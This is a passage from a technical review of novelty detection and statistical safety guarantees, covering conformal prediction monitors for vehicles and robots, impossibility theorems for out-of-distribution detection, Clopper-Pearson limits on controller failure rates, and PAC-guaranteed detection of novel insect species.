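A limit on misses is also possible when the calibration data contain labelled examples of what the system must find. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for detecting objects such as vehicles and explains that they differ in what they calibrate. Some calibrate only the boxes drawn around objects already found, so their guarantee may not cover a pedestrian the detector missed. Another method, SeqCRC, also calibrates the confidence threshold for reporting an object, so missed objects count towards the error it limits. It does not limit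 false alarms. Warning systems calibrated on recorded failures use the same idea.

Other monitors still limit only false alarms. For a robot that carries out learned tasks, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the probability of any false alarm during a whole successful run, provided conditions have not changed. Such a limit is more useful to an operator than one for each frame, but the guarantee does not cover failed runs, which the monitor is meant to catch.

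### Novel inputs and dangerous inputs

A detector that caught every novel input could still miss dangers. If the calibration data already contain a danger, the false-alarm limit restricts how often the detector can flag it, even though a safety engineer would want it flagged. Novel inputs can also be harmless. In Cai and Koutsoukos's experiment with painted lines, only 69 of the 105 attacked runs ended in a crash. The alarms in the other 36 were correct about novelty but were not needed to prevent a crash.

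In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should predict danger directly. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very different from those in training, but the network often kept the pole up. It performed well when the mass changed but tended to do worse as gravity increased.

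The argument is sound, but Lin and colleagues overstate the view they criticize. They cite Cai and Koutsoukos, among others, for an approach that "assumes that out-of-distribution inputs are always destructive". Cai and Koutsoukos wrote that such inputs "may lead to a large error", and said in their conclusion that novelty does not necessarily imply one. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions can still be a sensible precaution when nobody knows how the car will behave in them.

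Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts a vehicle's path over the next five time steps and calculates how much clearance the vehicle will have beyond a required minimum distance from obstacles. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than a safety margin. The monitor later compares each prediction with what happened. If the prediction overestimated the clearance by more than the margin, the monitor tends to widen the margin. Otherwise, it can narrow the margin slightly.

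This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, does not assume that conditions stay the same. With the researchers' settings, predictions are too optimistic by more than the margin in at most 10% of time steps over the long run. Over T steps, the limit is 10% plus 21/T, or 20.5% for 200 steps.

However, the limit applies to the share of all time steps in which the monitor errs, not to the share of dangers it misses. If the vehicle is in danger in only 5% of steps, the monitor could miss the danger every time and still meet the limit. The paper also proves that if the monitor raises no alarm throughout a long run, the vehicle keeps the required distance at least about 90% of the time on average. That offers little reassurance for a car, which could still be too close to an obstacle up to about 10% of the time.

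The researchers therefore had to measure the share of dangers that the monitor caught. On a simulated model car with noisy distance sensors, adaptive conformal prediction alone caught 96% of violations of the minimum distance. With five of the car's 21 sensor beams missing, it caught only 56%, although the guarantee was the same. After further training on recorded examples of its large prediction errors, the monitor caught 98% with noisy sensors and 94% with missing beams, usually almost five steps ahead. Between 76% and 79% of its warnings were correct.

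All these results assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle. In Cai and Koutsoukos's rain experiment, the car crashed because its estimate of the distance to the car ahead was wrong. A monitor using the same estimate could have predicted a safe stop.

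## Why no detector can be guaranteed to catch every kind of novelty

A better anomaly score would catch more of the dangers in the driving experiments. But without assumptions about the novel inputs, no score can turn a limit on false alarms into a limit on misses.

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate leaves 95% of normal inputs unflagged. If a fault produces only inputs from this unflagged group, the detector misses all of them. For example, a car's camera might freeze and keep sending the same ordinary picture of an empty road. The alternative distribution then consists of that one picture, so if the detector accepts it once, it will accept it every time, whatever is in front of the car.

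A detector that compares consecutive frames would detect the freeze, but the same argument applies to sequences of frames. Such a detector would probably accept a recording of an ordinary drive. A detector that flags inputs at random has some chance of catching any kind of novelty, but it flags novel inputs no more often than normal ones. A detector that flags everything misses nothing, but its false-alarm rate is 100%.

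The argument shows that undetectable alternatives exist, but not that they are likely to occur in practice. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector must also miss some kinds of novelty, yet it caught all 92 simulated runs with heavy rain.

### How distance limits detection

Even if a detector is not completely blind to a kind of novelty, its detection rate is low when the novel inputs are distributed much like normal ones. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of novel inputs. The total variation distance between them, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

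Once the score and the calibration set are fixed, the detector flags a fixed set of inputs, A. A new input's landing in A is an event, so its probabilities under Q and P differ by at most d:

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d

A different calibration set would give a different A, but d would stay the same. Averaged over calibration sets, P(A) is the false-alarm rate, which the conformal theorem limits to α. For a new input drawn independently of the calibration set, this gives:

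probability of flagging an input from Q ≤ α + d

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve, and a fault raises every reading by half a standard deviation. The total variation distance between normal and faulty readings is about 0.20. With a false-alarm rate α of 5%, no detector that judges one reading at a time can catch more than about 25% of the faulty readings. The best such detector flags every reading above the level that 5% of normal readings exceed, and it catches about 13% of the faulty ones.

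Averaging 100 independent readings can help because it makes the same fault ten times as large relative to the noise. The distance between normal and faulty averages is then almost 0.99, and the best detector catches more than 99.9% of faulty batches.

A large distance makes detection possible but does not ensure it. If the fault raises single readings by two standard deviations, the distance is 0.68, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 73% of faulty readings. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that flags unusually high readings catches 64% of the faulty ones, one that flags extremes in both directions catches 52%, and one that flags unusually low readings catches about 0.01%.

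### Differences that a score ignores

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives an example in which the distributions of normal and novel inputs are as far apart as possible, yet the detector does no better than chance. Each normal input is a pair of numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve, so the inputs form a round cloud on a plane. The detector flags points where the cloud is thin, so its score depends only on distance from the centre.

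The alternative distribution moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Normal points practically never fall on that line, so d = 1. But the scores have the same distribution as before, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags exactly 5% of the novel points. A detector that checked whether a point's two numbers were equal would catch them all with no false alarms.

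Zhang and colleagues prove that if a score gives the same value to many different inputs, as any practical score for images does, then it can't distinguish some novel distribution from the normal one. Among the inputs that share a score, one can make some rarer and others more common while keeping their total probability the same. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so the detector flags normal and novel inputs at equal rates at every threshold. The proof holds even if the designer knows the normal distribution exactly.

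Later papers contain similar results. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem that for any detector and any distribution of normal inputs, there is some distribution of novel inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) constructs two different distributions of novel inputs that both produce the same scores as normal inputs, so a single score cannot distinguish them from normal inputs or from each other.

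Generative models learn to produce images like their training data, and they can also estimate how probable a given image is. But models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles often assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. Some researchers concluded that pictures of house numbers really do lie in a high-probability region of the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs. Zhang and colleagues, trying to explain the failure, think it more plausible that the models' estimates are wrong.

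Even a small error in estimating probabilities can ruin a detector that flags improbable images as novel. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible novel ones. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the total probability onto the novel images gives each of them a probability of 1 in a million and leaves each normal image with 0.99 in a million. The model still generates normal images 99% of the time, but it assigns every novel image a higher probability than any normal one.

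The researchers also showed that a model can learn to avoid such errors. A model trained on pictures of clothing had an AUROC of 0.097 for handwritten digits, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then trained the same kind of model to give digits a low probability as well, which required showing it the digits, and the AUROC rose to 1.000.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm trained only on normal examples can eventually find the best detector in a given family for every possible pair of normal and alternative distributions. The only exception is the trivial case where all the detectors in the family flag the same inputs.

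The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either normal or novel. For example, an ordinary-looking scan might come from a working scanner or a faulty one. To make the fewest errors, a detector should accept such scans if faulty scanners are rare and flag them if faulty scanners are common. But the training data contain only scans from working scanners, so they are the same in both cases. The algorithm therefore has to choose the same detector in both, and that detector will be the wrong choice in at least one. This particular difficulty would disappear if the share of novel inputs were known in advance, as some algorithms assume.

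Detection can also be unlearnable when normal and novel inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for many families of classifiers with limited complexity, including typical neural networks of a fixed size. In ordinary classification, such families are learnable because the training data include examples of every class.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger result that removes the limit on complexity. Their proof uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Roughly, the novel inputs might all be a single number that never occurs among normal inputs. However many normal numbers the algorithm is trained on, it cannot determine which of the numbers missing from its training data is the novel one. If it accepts those numbers, it may accept the novel one, but if it flags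 them, it will flag almost every new normal input. This example also disproves a conjecture in the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' work that detection would be learnable if the family of detectors were simple enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share q of inputs is novel, no algorithm can keep its expected error rate below q(1 − q) for every pair of distributions that don't overlap. For q = 10%, that limit is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%, so in the worst case training improves on it by at most one percentage point.

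*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) relates novelty detection to learning a category only from examples that belong to it. It quotes a 1987 remark by Natarajan that, if the distribution can be arbitrary, any algorithm can be forced into error "with probability approaching unity". For one version of this learning problem, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) shows that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that learning is possible.

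Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and novel inputs don't overlap, and the family of detectors is rich enough. Digital images technically meet the first condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so a theorem about what happens with unlimited training data is little help there.

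### Learning without a fixed number of examples

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learning. In "uniform" learning, a number of examples fixed in advance must be enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. In "non-uniform" learning, the algorithm keeps collecting normal examples until it has enough, but nobody can say beforehand how many it will need.

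Suppose every novel input is more than a known distance from every input that the normal distribution can produce. An algorithm can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false-alarm rate falls as the examples cover more of the normal region. If that region could be any size, no fixed number of examples can guarantee a low false-alarm rate, so the learning is only non-uniform.

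The table shows their results for inputs described by lists of numbers. Every row also assumes that normal and novel inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum gap between normal and novel inputs | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how sharply the density of normal inputs, or of novel inputs, can change | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
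| A normal region with no holes or dents (a convex region) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| A convex normal region, and normal inputs that have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that non-uniform learning may help explain why detectors often work in practice despite the impossibility theorems. They also suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier. This second explanation seems at least as important, since many benchmarks pair normal images with very different novel ones, such as animals with house numbers.

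Even when detection is possible in theory, it can require an impractical number of examples. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly over a square whose sides are ten times the minimum gap. The algorithm needs a little over a hundred examples to accept 95% of normal inputs. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, it would need more than 10^139 examples to accept even half. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the space of possible images, so they may require far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't give the number.

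The algorithm also cannot check that the gap exists, because it is trained only on normal inputs. If the designer overestimates the gap, the detector may accept dangerous inputs just outside the normal region, and additional normal data will not reveal the mistake.

### Detectors that measure something else

Practical detectors rarely measure distance between raw images. Many reuse a classifier and use either its uncertainty about the label or its features, the internal numbers it computes from an image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measures novelty. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, and it may confidently label an airplane as one of them.

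In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on those three classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A common detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A broader test of uncertainty used 14 image classifiers and three collections of novel images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector based on the classifier's highest label probability missed 66.5% of novel images on average. Three other uncertainty scores missed over 60%. Even with the largest model, the scores missed 45% to 56% of the novel images in the hardest collection. Classifiers were often uncertain about normal images that contained several objects, which makes false alarms on such images more likely.

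The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues used a language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. At the same false-alarm rate, the uncertainty scores missed 95% to 96% of examples from a data set based on image captions, which is no better than flagging at random. Miss rates for examples adapted from a question-answering data set were 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

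The researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both normal and novel images to find out how much information the features contained. A designer who has never seen the novel images could not do this. Even with features from the largest model, this "oracle" had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below perfect on the hardest collection. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible.

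However, the oracle did considerably better than the real detectors. Much of the difference came from features that were irrelevant to the novelty. When the researchers used the novel images to choose which features to keep, the distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

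A more accurate model of normal inputs does not solve this problem. In the sensor example, a detector based on a perfect model of normal readings flags extremes in both directions, so it catches fewer faults than one that flags only high readings. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with image features, where a model got steadily better at detecting novel images as they made it fit the normal features less well.

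*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, makes its claim about supervised classifiers, and most of the experiments are on them. The longer version's title extends the claim to detection methods in general, for which there is less evidence.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a response to Li and colleagues, finds a similar gap. In 19 test settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled novel examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran also shows that a flawed test can make a detector score poorly. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a test that treated office memos as novel, even though the model had been trained on memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran checked 24 standard benchmark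 pairs and found signs of this mistake in only one, and attributes those signs to the similarity of the pair's two data sets.

### What a detection guarantee has to assume

Li and colleagues recommend that detectors estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how often novel inputs look like the one in question, so the designer needs to know or assume something about the distribution of novel inputs.

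If the designer knows the distribution of novel inputs exactly, the best detector flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning those that are most probable under that distribution relative to the distribution of normal inputs. This gives the highest possible detection rate for any chosen false-alarm rate. In the sensor example, this detector flags high readings. When the designer doesn't know the distribution of novel inputs, Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* for using a likelihood ratio with a proxy for it. The detector's performance then depends on how well the proxy matches the true distribution.

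Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by adding an "other" class to a classifier. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines.

A designer can make assumptions about where novel inputs lie instead of what they look like, as Garov and Chaudhuri do with their minimum gap. *GradPCA* similarly defines novel inputs as those that the distribution of normal inputs cannot produce. The frozen camera's picture of an empty road would not count as novel under that definition, even though it could cause a crash.

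Normal data alone cannot confirm either kind of assumption. Zhang and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that photographs of animals and vehicles never overlap with pictures of house numbers, but they acknowledge that nobody can test this. A safety engineer may have better grounds for such an assumption when the danger is specific, such as a sensor fault with well-understood physical effects.

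## A prediction-set guarantee read as a limit on controller failures

Engineers can test the whole system and count how often it fails instead of describing novel inputs in advance, but they then have to assume something about how they chose the test cases. Control engineers, who design the programs that steer vehicles and robots, often run such tests in simulation, and some have used conformal prediction to turn the failure count into a guarantee.

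Rudi Coppola and Manuel Mazo argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that three published papers wrongly read a prediction-set guarantee as a limit on controller failures, and that the papers' safety guarantees are therefore invalid. They found a real error in one paper, and a second paper relied on it. But their conclusion goes too far, because a method from 1934 justifies essentially the same limits.

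### 731 collisions

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, studied three simulated cars that had to avoid each other. A neural network had learned which starting positions and headings were safe. To check the network, they sampled random starting states from the region it marked as safe and simulated each one. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs ended in a collision, or about 0.02%.

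They then had to work out how large the unsafe share of the whole region might be. Each run gets a score that is higher the closer the cars came to colliding. In the standard conformal method, the engineer chooses r in advance, sets aside the r highest of N scores, and uses the highest remaining score as a threshold. Like a detector's false-alarm rate, the share of future runs above that threshold varies between samples and follows a Beta distribution. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives this distribution for continuous scores as Beta(r + 1, N − r).

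Lin and Bansal counted k collisions and then set r equal to k, rather than fixing r in advance. This put the threshold just short of a collision. They concluded that the safe share of the region follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. But the safe share is a fixed, unknown number, and the number of collisions varies between samples. A Bayesian could describe uncertainty about the safe share with a distribution, but only after choosing a prior.

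The paper also puts the region's probability of safety at (N − k)/(N + 1) or more, on average over samples. Suppose a controller fails 20% of the time and an engineer runs 10 trials. The formula gives at least 91% safety if there are no failures and at least 82% if there is one. Both figures are above the true 80%, so the formula overstates safety in about 38% of such tests. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) likewise objects to using an observed number of violations to define a marginal error rate.

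### Two calibration runs

Coppola and Mazo illustrate the mistake with only two calibration runs. A run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it is safe. The method predicts a set of possible outcomes for the next run, keeping each outcome whose p-value is above a chosen level. "Safe" always has a p-value of 1, so the set always includes it. With the level at 2/3, the results are:

| Failures in the two runs | p-value of "failure" | Predicted set |
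|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | Safe |
| 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 2 | 1 | Safe or failure |

For any E chosen in advance, the calibration-conditional guarantee gives at least E² confidence that the set has at least a 1 − E probability of containing the next outcome. If E is 80%, it gives at least 64% confidence that the set has at least a 20% probability of containing the next outcome.

Now suppose the controller fails 90% of the time. Both calibration runs fail with probability 81%, and the predicted set then contains both outcomes, so it cannot be wrong. The other 19% of the time, the set contains only "safe", which is correct for just 10% of new runs. The set therefore meets the 20% requirement with probability 81%, above the guaranteed 64%, but only when it lists every possible outcome.

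An engineer who got the answer "safe" might conclude, with 64% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 80%. For this controller, that conclusion would be wrong every time the method answered "safe". Coppola and Mazo confirmed the pattern in simulations with 50,000 pairs of calibration runs for each of 99 values of E. When the failure rate was slightly above E, the method reached its guaranteed confidence only by returning sets that contained everything.

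### A valid limit despite the faulty proof

The example still leaves room for some safety claims based on the theorem. Suppose the engineer decides beforehand to claim "the failure rate is at most 80%" if the set contains only "safe", and to claim nothing otherwise. If the true rate is 80% or less, the claim cannot be wrong. If the true rate is higher, both runs fail more than 64% of the time, so the engineer makes a false claim less than 36% of the time. The procedure is therefore valid with 64% confidence.

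Coppola and Mazo object that the interval from 0 to 80% never contains a failure rate above 80%. That is true, but any confidence interval can miss the true value. The confidence level limits how often the procedure produces an interval that misses, and here the intervals that contain every possible failure rate count as successes.

An engineer can run a similar test for every possible limit, adjusting the level each time, and report the lowest limit that the results support. This gives the Clopper-Pearson limit, the standard binomial confidence limit for a failure rate. After k failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit is the rate u at which so few failures would have a probability of only 5%:

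probability of k or fewer failures in n trials, if the failure rate is u = 5%

If every trial fails, the limit is 100%. In the two-run example, the limit at 64% confidence is 40% after no failures and 80% after one.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove that the limit is valid without using conformal prediction. The limit falls below the true failure rate only when the number of failures is unusually low, which happens less than 5% of the time. The paper is one of the three that Coppola and Mazo criticise, but their criticism concerns a remark after the proof that the limit could also be derived from a conformal result. That remark is also defensible, because repeating the test for every possible limit gives such a derivation.

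Lin and Bansal's final formula is also the Clopper-Pearson formula. It is valid if the engineer chooses the confidence first and then solves for the failure rate. With 731 collisions, it gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. This matches their figure, although their caption calls the 99.979% the confidence. Their case studies allowed an error probability of only 10⁻¹⁶, and even at that level the lower limit on the safe fraction with 731 collisions is about 99.973%. If they had compared a million candidate regions fixed in advance, the chance that any limit was wrong would still have been at most one in ten billion.

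So Coppola and Mazo go too far when they write in their abstract that this use of conformal prediction "does not provide valid safety guarantees". Their criticism is fair for the Beta distribution and the marginal claim, but not for the final limit. None of the three teams appears to have published a reply or correction. Coppola and Mazo's paper appeared in a journal in February 2025 and was a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, with the same claim in its abstract.

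In the third paper, *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) use Lin and Bansal's method for systems such as a simulated four-legged robot. Their guarantee is that, with a stated confidence, at most a stated share of the supposedly safe starting states lead to failure. The Clopper-Pearson limit can support a guarantee in this form, but to rely on it they must either fix the region before the test or allow for the search that selected it.

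Someone who prefers a conformal proof can repair it by allowing for every possible number of failures. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* does this by dividing the permitted error probability by one more than the number of trials. The repair makes the limit much looser in small tests. After 299 trials without a failure, the repaired 95% limit is 2.9%, while the Clopper-Pearson limit is just under 1%.

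### How many trials

If no trial fails, the Clopper-Pearson formula becomes simple. A controller with failure rate u passes n independent trials with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An engineer needs 299 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. After n such trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

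An engineer who sees a failure can still show a rate below 1%, but needs more trials: 473 with one failure or 628 with two. The engineer must choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure and adds 174 more to try to pass the 473-trial test. Under this procedure, a controller with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

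A good controller can also fail the test. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to use the same binomial formula, before collecting any data, to calculate the chance of passing. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Simpler approximations are unsafe for rare failures. The usual textbook interval, based on a bell curve, has zero width when no failures are observed, so ten trials without a failure would seem to prove that a controller never fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned controllers, uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for this reason.

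### Where the trials come from

The binomial limit does not depend on how the controller works, but the standard version assumes that trials are independent and have the same probability of failure. To support a claim about deployment, the trials must also represent the conditions the controller will operate in. Lin and Bansal's figure is a share of starting states, not of real journeys. If the remaining 0.02% includes positions that are common at a busy junction, cars there could fail on far more than 0.02% of journeys.

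*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) extends binomial limits to independent trials with unequal error probabilities. For a given average failure rate, a test with no failures is most likely when every trial has the same rate. The 299-trial rule therefore still works when some trials are harder than others, but its 1% limit then applies to the average failure rate across that mix of trials.

Vincent and colleagues assume that their simulator matches reality exactly, though they acknowledge that no simulator does. They also show how to allow for a known maximum difference between the two. If the simulator could understate the failure rate by up to 2 percentage points, an upper limit of 1% in simulation becomes 3% in reality. More simulated trials cannot bring that limit below 2%. Engineers need evidence from outside the simulator to know how large the difference might be.

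They also warn against testing several controllers and reporting the best one's limit as though no others had been tested. In one experiment, they compared 20 plans for a simulated robot hand moving an egg-shaped object and selected the one with the lowest upper limit on its cost. Without a correction, that limit held less than the promised 80% of the time. To choose among 20 controllers with 95% confidence, an engineer would need 594 clean trials of the chosen controller instead of 299, and would have to plan that many for each candidate. Testing the chosen controller on 299 fresh trials would also work.

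### The same mistake in a later paper

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) repeat Lin and Bansal's mistake. In their system, an ordinary driving program controls a simulated car until a learned estimate suggests danger, then a backup controller takes over. They correctly describe the guarantee on the estimate as marginal, and they acknowledge that changing when the car switches controllers can change the situations it encounters, so calibration and deployment data may no longer be exchangeable.

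To address this, they sensibly test the complete system on new simulated runs. But their theorem gives the same Beta distribution for the true probability of safety, and its proof again sets the conformal level after counting the failures. They do not cite Coppola and Mazo. The correction is simple, because the 5th percentile of their Beta distribution is one minus the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability.

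The limit also helps interpret the smaller experiments. A version with five learned estimates had two violations in 50 runs, and the best of the five used alone had one. The 95% upper limits on their violation rates are about 12% and 9%, so 50 runs are too few to tell which is safer. Both had far fewer violations than the ordinary driving program alone, which had 23.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a calibration-conditional guarantee for the prediction set it computes, rather than treating marginal coverage as a guarantee for one sample.

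### A limit on missed dangers

Engineers can use the same formula to put an upper limit on a detector's miss rate. Each trial is a dangerous situation, and the detector fails if it raises no alarm. If it raises an alarm in all 299 independently drawn situations, the engineer has 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of situations drawn in the same way. With three misses in 299, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

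The engineer must fix the detector and its threshold before the test, and must not test on dangerous examples that were used to set the threshold. The test examples must also be independent. At 20 frames a second, 299 consecutive frames cover only about 15 seconds of one situation, so they provide much less evidence than 299 separate situations.

If a danger arises in one out of 10,000 drives, a fleet needs about 3 million drives to encounter it 299 times. Testers therefore often have to stage or simulate dangers, and the limit then applies to the mixture they chose. If they stage 280 independent cases of fog and 19 of fallen trees, and the detector catches them all, the limit on the miss rate is just under 1% for that mixture but almost 15% for fallen trees alone.

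## Limiting missed species in insect surveys

Engineers who stage fog and fallen trees know which of their test cases are dangerous. Often, though, nobody has labelled any novel inputs, and the only examples are mixed into an unsorted batch of recent data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to limit the miss rate even then, if the designer knows roughly how common novel inputs are.

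One example is a survey of insects in freshwater samples, which scientists use to detect environmental change. A classifier trained on certain species will assign any other insect to one of those species, and the survey will reach wrong conclusions. The scientists want a detector that flags, say, 95% of the insects from species missing from the training data, so that an expert can examine them. Insects from the training species are the normal inputs, and all others are novel.

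### Finding the novel scores by subtraction

The method uses a clean sample, which contains only known species, and an unlabelled mixed sample from the survey itself. The scientists must also know what share of the insects in the survey are novel. The paper calls this share α, but this report calls it s because α already stands for the false-alarm limit.

A detector trained on clean data gives every insect an anomaly score. For any score x, let F₀(x) be the share of known insects that score x or lower. Let Fₘ(x) be the same share for the mixed population and Fₐ(x) the same share for novel insects, which the paper calls "aliens". The mixed population is a blend of the other two:

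Fₘ(x) = (1 − s)F₀(x) + sFₐ(x)

Rearranging gives the curve for the novel insects, although nobody has identified a single one:

Fₐ(x) = (Fₘ(x) − (1 − s)F₀(x)) / s

If the detector flags every insect that scores above x, then Fₐ(x) is its miss rate.

Suppose each sample contains 1,000 insects and a tenth of the mixed sample is novel. Suppose also that 600 of the clean insects and 545 of the mixed ones score x or lower. The 900 known insects in the mixed sample should account for about 540 of those. That leaves 5 of the 100 novel insects, so a threshold at x misses about 5% of them. It also flags 40% of known insects. To keep false alarms down, the algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is no more than a chosen level, q.

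This reverses the conformal guarantee. The limit on misses holds for any score, and a bad score leads to more false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the algorithm would achieve a 5% miss rate by flagging 95% of all insects.

### How many insects the theorem requires

Subtracting the known species magnifies errors in both curves. If 590 clean insects had scored x or lower instead of 600, the known species would account for only 531 of the 545, and the estimated miss rate would be 14% instead of 5%. An error of one percentage point in the clean curve therefore changes the estimate by nine points. The same error in the mixed curve changes it by ten points, and together the two errors can change it by up to 19.

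To estimate the miss rate to within 5 percentage points, both curves must therefore be accurate to about a quarter of a point. Liu and colleagues use a standard result on how fast such curves become accurate at every score at once. For an error allowance ε and confidence 1 − δ, the number of insects in each sample must satisfy:

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − s)/s)²

With a 5% error allowance and 95% confidence, each sample needs about 874 × ((2 − s)/s)² insects, where s is the fraction of insects that are novel. That is about 315,000 insects per sample if a tenth are novel, and about 34.6 million if one in a hundred is.

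The theorem then gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most q plus the error allowance ε. This guarantee is calibration-conditional because it applies to the two samples the scientists collected. If q and ε are both 5%, the guaranteed detection rate is 90%. Setting both to 2.5% raises that rate to 95%, but quadruples the required sample size to about 1.26 million when a tenth of insects are novel.

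With q set to 5%, 10,000 insects in each sample and a tenth of them novel, the theorem guarantees a detection rate of only 67%, because the error allowance is about 28 percentage points. A user could easily leave out this allowance and report a guaranteed rate of 95%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all novel insects, so a detector that catches 90% of them could miss every member of a crop-damaging species that makes up the other 10%.

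### Results on simulated and real data

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated items described by nine measurements. They created novel items by raising three or four of these measurements by three standard deviations. They scored the items with an isolation forest and set q to 5%.

The method needed far less data than the theorem requires. With 10,000 items in each sample and a tenth of the mixed items novel, the detector caught at least 92% of novel items in 95 of 100 runs. The theorem guarantees that result only with about 862,000 items in each sample, 86 times as many. Across all settings with this q, the theorem required between 38 and about 2,950 times as many items as the researchers used, and the gap was widest when novel items were rarest.

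The results may be slightly too favourable. The paper describes each mixed sample as containing a set proportion of novel items, whereas in a real survey the number would vary by chance. Detection was also poor in very small samples. With 100 items in each sample and one in a hundred novel, the average detection rate was 71%.

On real images, the detectors caught most novel items but raised many false alarms. In one test, a classifier learned 200 categories of small photographs, and photographs from another 800 categories counted as novel. The detector caught 90% to 95% of the novel photographs, depending on how common novel photographs were in the data, but also flagged 62% to 67% of normal ones. For handwritten digits, it caught 96% to 97% of novel images and flagged 33% to 40% of normal ones.

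Suppose novel insects were as hard to recognise as those photographs, and a survey of 10,000 insects contained 1,000 novel ones. An expert would have to examine about 6,500 flagged specimens to find 900 of them, compared with about 9,000 specimens without the detector.

*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, reports false-alarm rates that varied even more. On six standard data sets, they ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the data set and the share of novel items.

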